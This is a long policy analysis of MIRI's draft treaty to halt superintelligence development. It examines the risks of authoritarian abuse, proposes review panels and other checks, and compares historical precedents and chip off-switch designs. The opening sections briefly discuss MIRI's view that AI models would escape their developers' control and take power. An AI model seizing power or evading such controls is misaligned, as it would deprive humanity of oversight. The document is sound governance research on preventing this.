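Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse their scheme for authoritarian ends, but they mainly reply that the present course is far more dangerous in this respect. They think a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. If the company aligns it, so that it reliably does what its makers intend, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt, they argue, would give everyone time to set up better institutions first.

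The paper gives no derivation for that range, but the general idea is plausible. The only people with real authority over such a system might be a company's chief executive, a few senior engineers and perhaps some government officials. A governing body in which two governments watch each other would concentrate power less than that.

But the argument is hard to reconcile with the authors' other beliefs. A handful of people can rule through a superintelligence only if they control it, and MIRI thinks they almost certainly would not. In its summary of Barnett and Scher's research, MIRI says that even if the United States won the race, the AI models would end up with the power.

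Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first developers have a 10 per cent chance of controlling what they build and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of becoming the world's permanent rulers. The race then carries a 5 per cent risk of human tyranny and a 90 per cent risk of losing control to AI. A halt with a 10 per cent risk of tyranny would double the first risk, but it could still be much the better choice because it would avoid most of the second. On assumptions like MIRI's, then, the case for a halt rests on preventing extinction, and the claim that it would also reduce authoritarianism is doubtful.

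If developers have a nine in ten chance of keeping control, the risk of tyranny from the race rises to 45 per cent. This reply is therefore strongest against people who are optimistic about alignment, such as Belrose and Matthew Barnett. They could dispute the even chance that control leads to tyranny by arguing that no small group ends up in charge if many companies and countries reach similar capabilities at about the same time.

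Belrose goes further and argues that a pause makes a sudden concentration of power more likely. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, so hardware would become sixteen times more cost-effective during a ten-year pause. When the pause ended, whoever moved first could use all that improvement at once. Her objection is weaker against the MIRI draft than against the 2023 proposals, most of which did not restrict hardware. The draft restricts research into better AI chips and lets the council cap their production, so there would be less unused capacity to exploit. But these controls would extend the governing body's powers further, to an industry that also serves science and medicine.

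MIRI's own assessments of the risk of bad lock-in under a halt have varied. Barnett and Scher rated it "Mid". In a later summary of their work, MIRI says an international off switch would "help prevent authoritarian lock-in". In a footnote, it calls the risk "relatively low" if "the international community" builds the switch together. It also admits that any safe path means giving fewer parties control over AI, and says the risk would be greater if one country had gained a decisive advantage before the halt.

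The November draft lies somewhere between those two cases, because many countries could join but only the United States and China would decide. The footnote's reassurance applies best to something like the September version, which has a conference of all members. It is much less clear that it applies to a council of two countries. The same summary suggests that leaving development to many companies may carry a slightly lower risk of lock-in than a single American project, because it is more decentralised. That makes the figure of one to ten individuals look more like a bad case than a typical one.

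Even if Scher and colleagues are right about the race, their comparison shows at most that a halt is better than no halt. A halt would prevent the race with or without an appeals panel, so the danger of racing is no reason to omit the panel. The comparison would count against stronger checks only if they made the halt harder to enforce, and Scher and colleagues do not claim that in their answer on authoritarianism.

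### Safeguards at home, and a text for negotiation

Scher and colleagues propose their three safeguards only for cases "where domestic implementation expands the government's power", meaning an American or Chinese agency that gains new authority over its own citizens. That is a serious concern, but it is different from abuse of the international body's powers.

They also cite national precedents. The United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research, which shows that a democracy can hold such powers without becoming a dictatorship. But the governing body differs in how its decisions can be challenged. An American company that objects to an export decision can complain to Congress, talk to the press and, within limits, go to court. Under the MIRI draft, a South Korean laboratory that objects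 to an American inspector's refusal can ask its own government to raise the matter with a council on which the United States has a veto.

The safeguards would be useful if someone applied them to the governing body. Narrow authority would mean limiting the power to ban research that undermines verification. Transparency would mean publishing the technical body's decisions with reasons. Multilateral control is the hardest to judge, because two countries already count as multilateral in a loose sense, but a third country needs somebody other than those two to have a say.

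The authors also answer that the text is only an example for governments to negotiate. Scher and colleagues think its contents might be split among several agreements. Separate treaties created the IAEA, banned the spread of nuclear weapons and limited American and Soviet missiles, so a separate treaty could create a tribunal for AI. MIRI also describes a gradual path, in which the two countries would first make simple commitments, such as not using AI to attack critical infrastructure, then exchange information, and only later accept verified limits on training. This would give negotiators time to add checks as they went.

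This is a reasonable defence of any single omission, and it would be silly to treat a research team's draft as if two governments had signed it. But an example draft influences a negotiation by listing what there is to discuss, so if it leaves out a tribunal, one of the negotiators has to ask for one. The first two parties would be the United States and China, and neither has much reason to invite judges to overrule it. The laboratories and researchers who would benefit most from a tribunal would not be part of the negotiations.

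Hasty adoption makes this worse. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for "rapid adoption" once world leaders are alarmed, and MIRI suggests that a crisis or a near miss might provide the political will. Governments that adopt a text in a hurry are likely to keep its gaps. They may also postpone the difficult parts, as the UN did when it promised Haiti a claims commission and never set one up.

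### The post on authoritarianism

When MIRI's team announced the draft on 18 November 2025, it said it planned follow-up posts on subjects including ways of evading the agreement, the reasons for its compute thresholds, and the threat of authoritarianism it might enable. According to MIRI's list of the team's posts, the team covered the thresholds the same day and cheating by members the next, and within a week had also covered countries outside the agreement and compared the plan with a military coalition.

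The post on authoritarianism was still not on the list in late November 2026. The team had published fifteen other items since the announcement, about half of them on detecting or preventing violations. One, from June 2026, bears on one form of abuse, theft by inspectors. It examines how trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a chip that other software on the machine cannot read, could help with privacy-preserving monitoring. Inspectors would have less to steal if they could confirm that a training run was legal without seeing the code.

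Without the post, two paragraphs in the November paper remain the authors' fullest published answer. The missing post doesn't prove that they are indifferent, because research teams often drop plans, and these authors may have discussed the subject elsewhere.

The order of the posts is also some evidence of the team's priorities. They wrote quickly about how states might cheat, the objection that governments and arms control experts raise first. Starting there makes sense, because a halt is useless if cheating can't be detected. A year later, though, the work around the draft has the same imbalance as its text.

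### Leaving verification to states

The structure of the November draft partly addresses the fear of world government. Scher and colleagues leave most verification to the two leading states, so the technical body would have inspectors and files but no army, police force or spies. A Director-General who wanted to become a dictator would have very few means of seizing power, and either state could veto his decisions.

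This is a good answer to the charge that a halt requires a single world authority. In the MIRI draft, two rivals watch each other because neither trusts the other, and this monitoring would replace much of the policing that Matthew Barnett assigns to a global police force. It also makes overreach by the body's own staff less dangerous than in MAGIC, where the central institution would hold the world's most advanced AI.

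But leaving verification to states moves the risk of abuse to the two leading states. Article IX would require every member to create or empower a national agency to enforce the research ban. A researcher in Shanghai would then face a Chinese agency with new reasons to ask about her work and her foreign contacts. If that agency harassed her for criticising the government and used files that the governing body had passed on, the abuse would rely partly on the body's power. The agency could easily obtain such files because the draft requires that both countries receive everything. Making the central body smaller would reduce its direct role in abuse without making the researcher any safer.

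A post that MIRI published a week after the draft makes the problem clearer. In it, MIRI compares the agreement to the alliance of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Old enemies worked together because they faced something worse, and MIRI argues that superintelligence could have the same effect on the United States and China. It adds that "coalitions only last so long as their threat does", which would reassure anyone worried about powers that outlive their purpose.

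Germany's surrender in May 1945, however, visibly ended the war in Europe. No comparable event would mark the end of the threat from superintelligence, so the coalition's leaders would have to announce it themselves. The leading wartime allies also kept some of their privileges, including the vetoes they wrote for themselves into the UN Charter in 1945 and still have. The post acknowledges that coalition members plan for the period after the threat, and it cites the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the postwar financial system, as an example to follow. It does not discuss what a coalition might do to countries that obstruct it.

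The alliance in MIRI's comparison did have such a case. In August 1941, two months after Churchill welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally, Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran to secure its oil and a supply route. They promised in a treaty to leave within six months of the end of the war. British troops left on time, but Soviet troops missed the deadline and withdrew only in May 1946, after Iran complained to the UN and the United States pressed Moscow to go. Iran recovered its territory largely because another great power took its side. Under the MIRI draft, a weaker state would depend on the same kind of disagreement between the two council members.

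## Would strong safeguards make such a regime unenforceable?

A right of appeal helps guilty laboratories as well as innocent ones, because nobody can be sure which are guilty until their appeals are over. Defenders of a halt could therefore reply that the missing checks would take too much time.

### The argument from speed

Suppose inspectors learn that a company is training a banned model in a hidden data centre. If the governing body must wait for an appeal to be decided before it can stop the training, the company will appeal even with a hopeless case, because it can keep training in the meantime. If the company's government has a veto, the body may never be able to act. Strict limits on the use of information could also help the company, since inspectors barred from comparing their findings with another country's intelligence might miss the shipping record that reveals where the data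 centre is.

Winning the case late would accomplish little, because somebody can copy a finished model onto a few drives and hide it, unlike a missile silo. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. After that, the authorities would also have to control how people run AI models, which would take more invasive measures. If they are right, a regime with slow procedures could end up watching people more closely than one with fast procedures.

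Slow rulings might also lead to more violence, because a government that believes a rival's project could kill everyone will not wait six months for a ruling. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of hours and days for disputes, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. They add that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

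This argument is mostly implicit in writing about AI. Scher and colleagues do not claim that a court or a right of complaint would make their agreement unenforceable, but several of their choices suggest this view. They limit how many parties must approve a change, and they write that technical details should change rapidly, "subject to slower review". That wording favours review after a change over review before it, and is fully compatible with an independent reviewer.

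### How long could a reviewer take?

Based on the MIRI draft's figures, whether a prior review would come too late depends on the size of the cluster. The largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100 chips, would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster a hundred times larger would get there in 7.3 days, and one a thousand times larger in about 17.5 hours. The times for the larger clusters are slightly too short because they ignore the efficiency lost when thousands of chips exchange data.

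| H100 chips | Price of the chips in 2025 | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Result of a 30-day prior review that starts with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | The review ends with 700 days of training left |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 7.3 days | The run ends 23 days before the review |
| 16,000 | $500 million | 17.5 hours | The run ends 29 days before the review |

For both larger clusters, a 30-day review before a stop would be useless. An immediate stop with review afterward could work if somebody notices the run in time, which means within hours for 16,000 chips. The draft gives a host state 24 hours to admit challenge inspectors, so a run of that size could finish before they got in, even if nobody had appealed. Only monitoring already in place, or a remote switch, would be fast enough.

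But the body would not need to wait for the training run. Under the MIRI draft, owning an undeclared cluster of more than sixteen H100s is already a violation, and a review could start as soon as someone found it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) said that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home. A site with 16,000 of them would use as much electricity as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A cluster of 1,600 is therefore the hard case to enforce, since it might escape notice for months and then finish an illegal run in a week.

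Crossing the threshold would not in itself be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, and developers have already trained many models beyond it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take 16,000 chips about 73 days, so a 30-day review would finish before the run did if it began within the first six weeks. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, training a model with the same capability two years later would take only about eight days. Nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, which is a good reason to stop a suspicious run before reviewing it.

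### The cost of a mistaken stop

Stopping first means innocent laboratories will sometimes lose a month. If AI chips stay useful for about four years, thirty days is 2 per cent of their working life. At 2025 prices, that idle time would cost the owner about $1 million for a cluster of 1,600 chips and $10 million for one of 16,000. The company would still have to pay its staff and might miss a product launch. But it would keep its work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one.

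Stopping a whole data centre could do much more harm. Suppose it also runs a model that a hospital uses to read scans. A court can compensate the hospital a year later, but it cannot undo the delay in patients' diagnoses. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could instead limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make large-scale training impractical while existing models, including the hospital's, kept running.

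Whether mistaken stops are worth their cost depends on how often they happen and how dangerous the real violations are. Suppose one stop in fifty catches a violation (an invented rate) and each mistaken stop idles 16,000 chips. The body would then waste about $490 million of chip time for every violation it caught. Anyone who thinks a violation carries even a small risk of extinction will find that cheap, but someone who shares Matthew Barnett's doubts about the danger may not.

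These figures also depend on the stop ending after thirty days. A Director-General could ruin a small company by renewing the order several times, even if judges later found every renewal unlawful. Bustani waited fifteen months for his judgment, and a start-up with no product to sell could run out of money long before that. Later review therefore protects a company only if it is quick and the reviewer can end the stop.

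### The veto in the Baruch Plan

The same argument about speed arose over the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. The line between dangerous and harmless work would need constant re-examination, like the thresholds in the MIRI draft. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

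Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch did not want the veto to protect a state that broke its promises about atomic weapons. "To delay may be to die," he told the commission. He estimated that a country might need twelve months to build a bomb after seizing one of the Authority's plants, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

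Twelve months would leave time for even a thirty-day hearing, but a veto could block punishment indefinitely. Baruch's estimate therefore strongly supports denying the accused state a veto over its own punishment, but it is a weak argument against letting an independent panel examine the evidence quickly.

On 24 July 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) explains that the Authority would have decided by majority vote, and that the United States clearly held the majority. The Soviet Union saw the veto as protection against capture, because without it a group of states friendly to Washington could have run the Soviet nuclear industry and called for punishment if Moscow resisted. This concern was reasonable, and so was Baruch's concern that the veto would let states cheat.

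Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called Baruch's position on the veto "unrealistic". In October he still said that the United States would refuse to sign any atomic agreement that included a veto, according to *United States' Stand*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The commission approved the main lines of his plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

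The Baruch Plan's strict enforcement rules never took effect because the Soviet Union, the country they were mainly meant for, never accepted them. A compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the plan, though. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

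The MIRI draft's consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, a veto that Baruch refused the Soviet Union. This probably weakens enforcement more than any of the safeguards the draft leaves out would. An appeals panel might delay action against a South Korean laboratory for a few weeks, but the consensus rule could prevent any action against the two countries best placed to build superintelligence.

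### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can protect states from abusive inspections without giving cheats much time to hide evidence. Under Article IX, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The OPCW's Director-General immediately checks that the request is in order and begins preparations. The accused state must be notified at least twelve hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

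The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote to stop it within twelve hours. The council has 41 members, so 31 would have to vote against the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both had seats, nine of the remaining 39 members could ensure that the inspection went ahead by not voting to stop it.

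After the inspection, the council reviews whether the accused state broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Both states can take part, and an accuser that abused the procedure may have to pay some of the costs. Together, these rules discourage harassment and add almost no delay, because the council's earlier review takes place while the inspectors prepare to travel.

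The convention's voting rules also favour speed. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the conference of all members seeks consensus before it votes, while the executive council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its members. He writes that the usual explanation is the need for prompt decisions on possible noncompliance, which a consensus rule could easily block. Trapp, who advised the convention's negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, adds that states cannot use its dispute procedures to get around the rules on noncompliance.

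Protecting secrets adds further delay. The inspected state may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose alternatives to full access. The convention's verification annex allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Chemical weapons often leave traces that last longer than that. An AI company could delete its training records within minutes, but would have much more trouble removing 1,600 chips and their cooling equipment. A similar delay would therefore do less harm to an inspection meant to count chips than to one meant to find evidence of a particular training run.

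Scher described the challenge inspections in the earlier version of MIRI's treaty as similar to those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the council oppose it, but MIRI's November draft requires every council member to agree. The convention's inspections are therefore harder to obstruct. They are also harder to abuse, because an accused state gets a review of whether the accuser abused the procedure, which the draft does not explicitly provide.

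However, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first two decades. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but never asked for an inspection. With no requests to consider, the council never used its power to stop one. States may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear the accused, that a request would reveal what their spies knew, or that the target would demand an inspection in return.

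States also had gentler options. Trapp describes how the OPCW settled many problems through informal clarification, technical assistance and fact-finding, which he thinks worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria. Governments sometimes preferred force there. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The Arms Control Association (2021) later urged the convention's members to set a precedent by using the procedure.

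The procedure is therefore promising but untested. The attackers in 2018 also had a fast procedure available and did not use it, which weakens the hope that fast rulings will keep states from using force.

### Kadi and the terrorist sanctions list

The UN's terrorist sanctions are a better test of later review, because they operated for years without any before some was added. From 1999 a committee of the Security Council's members kept a list of people and organisations linked to the Taliban and later to al-Qaeda, and every UN member had to freeze the assets of those listed. The committee decided by consensus, in private and without hearing the people it named.

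In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list, and the European Union froze his assets. He denied supporting terrorism and sued. A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to examine a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It held that it could not review the Security Council's decision but could review the EU regulation that put it into effect. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because nobody had told him the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself or get effective court review.

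The judgment did not require a hearing before a freeze, because a person who was warned could move the money first. The judges objected to the lack of an effective review afterwards, and they left Kadi's freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. An order to stop AI training could likewise take effect at once, with the evidence going to a reviewer soon after.

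The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The European Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and the Court of Justice ruled against them on 18 July 2013. It held that a listing needs at least one reason backed by enough evidence, and found that Kadi's had none. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him. Review after the fact eventually worked for Kadi, but an AI laboratory would not survive an eleven-year wait.

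Meanwhile, in December 2009, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost took up the post in 2010. At first she could only gather information and present the arguments to the committee, where a single member could keep a person on the list. In June 2011 the Council changed the rules so that a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after sixty days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council.

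The sanctions remain in force while the Ombudsperson reviews a case, so a listed person cannot use the procedure to move money. Some governments have agreed to show the Ombudsperson classified information that the petitioner cannot see. This is less fair than an open trial, but it partly addresses the worry about secrecy, because an independent person can check intelligence without publishing it.

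Prost left in 2015, and her successors have continued the work. The office accepted around a hundred petitions in its first dozen years or so, and well over half of those it decided ended in removal. This does not mean that most people on the list were innocent, because people with good cases are more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson asks whether there are grounds for keeping a name on the list now, not whether the committee was right to add it. A former fundraiser who has plainly cut his ties can come off the list even if the original decision was correct.

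It is hard to show that the reform weakened the sanctions. The list lost some names, but the freezes still took effect immediately. In 2015 the Security Council extended the regime to Islamic State, so governments evidently still found it useful. The reform also lowered the risk that European courts would keep striking down listings, although the Court of Justice held in 2013 that the UN's improved procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

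The Ombudsperson has weaknesses that matter for an AI body. A case can take most of a year, which is acceptable for some frozen bank accounts but too slow for a laboratory. The post was also vacant for almost a year between 2017 and 2018. A council that disliked its reviewer could weaken the review in the same way, by delaying the appointment of a successor without changing the rules.

### Which safeguards cost enforcement?

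A veto for the accused state weakens enforcement the most, because it can block it permanently. An appeal that suspends an order against an illegal training run is the next most damaging, since even a few days' delay may be enough to finish the run. If the order stays in force during the appeal, a violator gains no extra training time, however many appeals it files.

A laboratory's appeal against a refusal of permission does not weaken enforcement while it is pending, because the laboratory cannot start the run until it wins. The delay hurts only the laboratory. The main risk is that the reviewer mistakenly approves a dangerous run. Inspectors can make the same mistake, but judges who know little about AI might make it more often, so a reviewing panel would need technical experts as well as lawyers.

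Research papers need a similar rule. Nobody can recall a dangerous method once it is public, so the body has good reason to hold a paper back while a reviewer reads it. If the reviewer had a deadline, the university group whose paper exposed errors in the inspections would lose a few weeks. Without a deadline, the body could easily bury criticism by extending the hold indefinitely.

Judges can lift a pause after the fact, but they cannot undo a military strike or the deaths it causes, so a strike should be reviewed beforehand. If the governing body can switch off the chips first, it can safely take time to decide whether they should be destroyed. But if 1,600 hidden chips are running in a hostile country that refuses inspection, there may be no way to pause them, and a week of review could let the run finish. In that case, the defenders of speed are right that a safeguard could prevent enforcement.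 They still need to explain why the attacking state should judge its own evidence, since a panel on permanent call might be able to examine it within a day.

Some limits on information would weaken enforcement more than others. If the technical body had to withhold inspection results from American and Chinese analysts, the analysts might fail to connect a declared chip with a smuggled one. Banning the use of the results in trade disputes, banning their transfer to companies, and recording everyone who opens a file would not hide anything from the analysts. Such rules are hard to enforce against an intelligence service, but they do not make cheating on the agreement easier.

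Expiry dates on emergency orders also carry a risk, because a necessary limit might lapse after thirty days if the council is deadlocked. The MIRI draft already allows that risk.

Most of the remaining checks would barely slow enforcement. An audit of last year's inspections does not delay today's, and a fair procedure for dismissing the Director-General does not keep inspectors out of a building. Staff who report corruption might reveal inspection methods that a cheat could exploit, but a confidential channel would limit that risk. An enforcement body that sells secrets or protects its favourites also loses the cooperation it needs, as UNSCOM did when its links with American intelligence became public.

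### Would states accept a body without checks?

The opposite worry is that a body without checks would be unenforceable because states would refuse to join or obey it. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan fits this view, though Stalin may not have wanted any agreement. Scher and colleagues partly accept this view. They write that the permanent members of the Security Council and other powerful countries will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. To make the agreement more acceptable, they would also allow less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, but they recognise that other countries may consider such exceptions unfair.

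This argument works best for powerful states, which are likely to demand checks that would seriously weaken enforcement. The United States and China can insist on a veto because no halt is possible without them. Brazil has less bargaining power, and a researcher in Shanghai has none. Safeguards for these weaker parties would weaken enforcement much less, but negotiators could get all the signatures they needed without including them.

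The Kadi case shows how individuals can gain some leverage over an international body on which they have no seat. The UN Security Council needed European governments to freeze Kadi's money, and he could challenge the freeze in courts that had authority over those governments. An AI body would depend on national authorities in the same way, especially in the few countries that control the chip supply chain.

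Suppose the council, acting on secret intelligence, has the Netherlands stop the Dutch firm ASML from servicing its machines at a South Korean chip factory, and the factory's owner denies any violation. If the order took effect through EU law, the owner or ASML might persuade a European court to hear the case, and the judges could ask whether anyone independent had examined the evidence. If nobody had, they might annul the order, perhaps after a few months' grace, as in 2008. The governing body would then lose its power over the only company that makes those machines because it had no independent reviewer, even though the review could have taken place after the order took effect.

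## Which checks could be added, and at what cost?

Negotiators could close most of the gaps in the MIRI draft without slowing its inspectors, because almost all the missing checks can operate while an order stays in force. The larger drawback is political, because most of the amendments would take power from the United States and China, and no halt can work without those two countries.

### A panel for firms, researchers and smaller states

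The most useful amendment would create an independent review panel. Any firm, researcher or state harmed by an order could appeal to the panel, which could reverse the order and award compensation. The order would stay in force until the panel ruled. The panel would help address overreach and capture, and victims of a leak could also seek redress there.

Six Western European governments accepted something similar in 1951, when they signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community. Its executive, the High Authority, regulated two industries that countries needed to wage war. Coal and steel companies could challenge its decisions in court, including on the ground that it had misused its powers. The court could annul a decision and award damages, but the decision stayed in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspended it.

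The council should not choose the judges. The draft's three-yearly review conference of all member states could elect nine judges, three at a time, for single nine-year terms. Each judge would stay until a successor took over, so nobody could weaken the panel by leaving seats empty, as happened with the UN's Ombudsperson.

If the panel had to decide each case within fourteen days, the South Korean laboratory whose approved training run became illegal overnight would still have to stop at once. But if the panel found the evidence for the cut weak, it could let the run finish after a delay of at most fourteen days instead of thirty.

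Council members fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would pay for mistakes, at roughly $10 million for every 16,000 chips left idle for thirty days. That gives both governments a reason to want careful orders, but also to oppose the panel.

The panel would be a greater risk to secrecy than to speed. Its judges would have to see intelligence, and a company with a hidden data centre might sue mainly to learn how the inspectors had found it. British and Canadian courts handle similar cases with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the party who can't see it. A government could also pay its companies to flood the panel with weak claims, so the panel should be able to dismiss those quickly and charge the claimants legal costs.

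The judges might overreach too. If they could set the FLOP thresholds, they would become a second governing body with less technical knowledge than the first. They should only ask whether the body followed its own rules and had enough evidence for what it did.

### Emergency orders and amendments

The loophole in the Director-General's emergency power is easy to close. A new rule could bar him, for a year after an emergency change lapses, from issuing another with substantially the same effect without a council vote. Without the word "substantially", he could replace an expired limit of 10²³ FLOP with one of 1.1 × 10²³. The rule would also have to cover the ordinary procedure in Article XIV, or he would use that instead.

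Having orders expire unless both council members renew them limits overreach and stops temporary powers from becoming permanent. It would barely delay action, since the first order would still take effect at once. But either member could demand a trade concession from the other before renewing a limit that everyone needed. To reduce that risk, the panel could extend the order once, by thirty days, if the Director-General brought new evidence.

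None of these checks would last if the two council members could delete them. An amendment should therefore require approval by two-thirds of all member states as well as the council's consensus. This would make capture harder without slowing changes to thresholds, which could keep their own faster procedure. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention also separates amendments from technical changes, and suggest that their agreement could use similar language.

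A two-thirds rule risks preventing any change. Scher and colleagues note that nobody has amended the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons or formally amended the Outer Space Treaty. In an agreement with 100 members, 34 could keep a halt in place after it was no longer necessary, or sell their votes. The rule should therefore apply only to amendments that widen the body's powers or weaken a check. Ending the halt could require the council's consensus and a simple majority.

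An expiry date would be a firmer limit. The coal and steel treaty had a fifty-year term and expired in 2002. But a fixed date suits a halt less well, because laboratories could prepare for it and start dangerous training runs as soon as the halt ended. A safer rule would require each review conference to vote, using published evidence, on whether the conditions for lifting the restrictions had been met. The halt would continue in the meantime, but the council would have to defend it in public every three years.

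### Who should judge a Protective Action?

In the Brazilian case, the state that attacked the data centre could block any finding against itself. The obvious amendment is to bar a council member from taking part in judging its own Protective Action. The UN Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on its peaceful settlement, although the Security Council has rarely applied this rule in recent decades.

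On a council of two, however, excluding the attacker would leave its main rival as the only judge. If the United States had sabotaged the data centre, China alone would decide whether the attack was justified. It could condemn a necessary attack to embarrass Washington, and under Article XI it could then require the United States to give up AI hardware. Exclusion would therefore replace one risk of abuse with another unless the council had more members or somebody else judged the case.

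The review panel would be a better judge, and it should be able to award only compensation. Brazil could then recover the cost of its data centre, but neither superpower could use the case to disarm the other. Countries outside the agreement should also have the right to seek compensation, since Protective Actions can be taken against them too.

This review would not delay an attack, because it would take place afterwards. The drawback is again the loss of secrecy, since the attacker would have to show the panel its intelligence or pay compensation. Fear of a bad ruling might also make a government hesitate when it ought to act. But a government that sincerely believed a data centre might lead to human extinction would accept the risk of having to pay for the building. Liability would mostly discourage attacks based on weak evidence or commercial motives.

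### Whistleblowers, auditors and the head

Article X should extend its whistleblower protection to the body's own staff and inspectors when they report misconduct inside it, and should bar the body from punishing them. Reports would go to an office under the review panel rather than to the technical body, whose duty to share everything with the United States and China might force it to reveal who had complained.

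This check helps against all four forms of abuse without causing delays. But it could expose inspection methods, and a spy caught copying training code might claim to have been gathering evidence. Protecting only reports made to the panel's office would limit both risks. If the office ignored a report for, say, ninety days, the employee could take it to the member states.

An outside auditor, elected by the review conference, should also examine the body's spending and decisions every year and publish the results. If the results showed that inspectors had refused 40 of 100 training runs from South Korean companies and 4 of 100 from American ones, the gap wouldn't prove favouritism, but the inspectors would have to explain it. The auditor could also check who had opened confidential files, because the draft already requires a log of access to training data.

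Publication might help cheaters learn which sites inspectors rarely visit, and an auditor might spy for the country that nominated them. Publishing the sensitive figures a year late and rotating auditors between countries would reduce these problems. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA publishes regular, detailed reports even though its statute protects industrial secrets, so confidentiality is a weak reason to publish nothing.

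The review conference could also remove the Director-General by a two-thirds vote, as in MIRI's September draft, but only on stated grounds and after a hearing before the panel. A great power could still pressure the voters, as the United States did over Bustani, but it would also have to persuade independent judges, who would rule before the successor took office.

### What Washington and Beijing would resist

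The United States and China would probably accept the limit on emergency orders, because it gives them more control over the Director-General. They might also accept audits of the budget they fund and protection for technical staff who report corruption. They would be more reluctant to extend that protection to their own inspectors, some of whom are likely to come from intelligence services.

The United States and China would probably both fight the review panel, especially its power to judge Protective Actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and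 declared the tribunal's 2016 ruling void.

Their objections would differ in other areas. The United States has been hostile even to judges in trade disputes. It blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear cases. China joined the European Union and others in a substitute appeals system the next year, so it might tolerate a panel that heard complaints only from companies and states. It would object more to complaints from individuals, since a researcher in Shanghai could then tell foreign judges how a Chinese agency had used the body's files.

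The two countries would also dislike sharing the power to amend, because it would make the agreement slower to adapt. Letting only the council propose amendments might reduce that objection, since the two countries would keep their veto and lose only the ability to change the rules by themselves.

Other countries have some bargaining power. The Netherlands and South Korea could make their cooperation on chip equipment and memory conditional on having a review panel. If they settled for better treatment of their own companies instead, poorer countries and individual researchers would gain nothing.

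### Chips that need several signatures

Article VII would allow the council to disable chips remotely, but a voting rule offers little protection if one government's engineers hold the only key. Hardware could make the vote harder to evade.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip containing thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential operation. Each circuit has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls with every operation. The operation stops when the allowance reaches zero. Each licence is issued for a random number the circuit has just generated, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room without an internet connection. Even 10,000 of these circuits would take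 up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an H100.

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, so that a thief with one key could not unlock the chips. That protects against theft but can make abuse easier, because if every party must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing.

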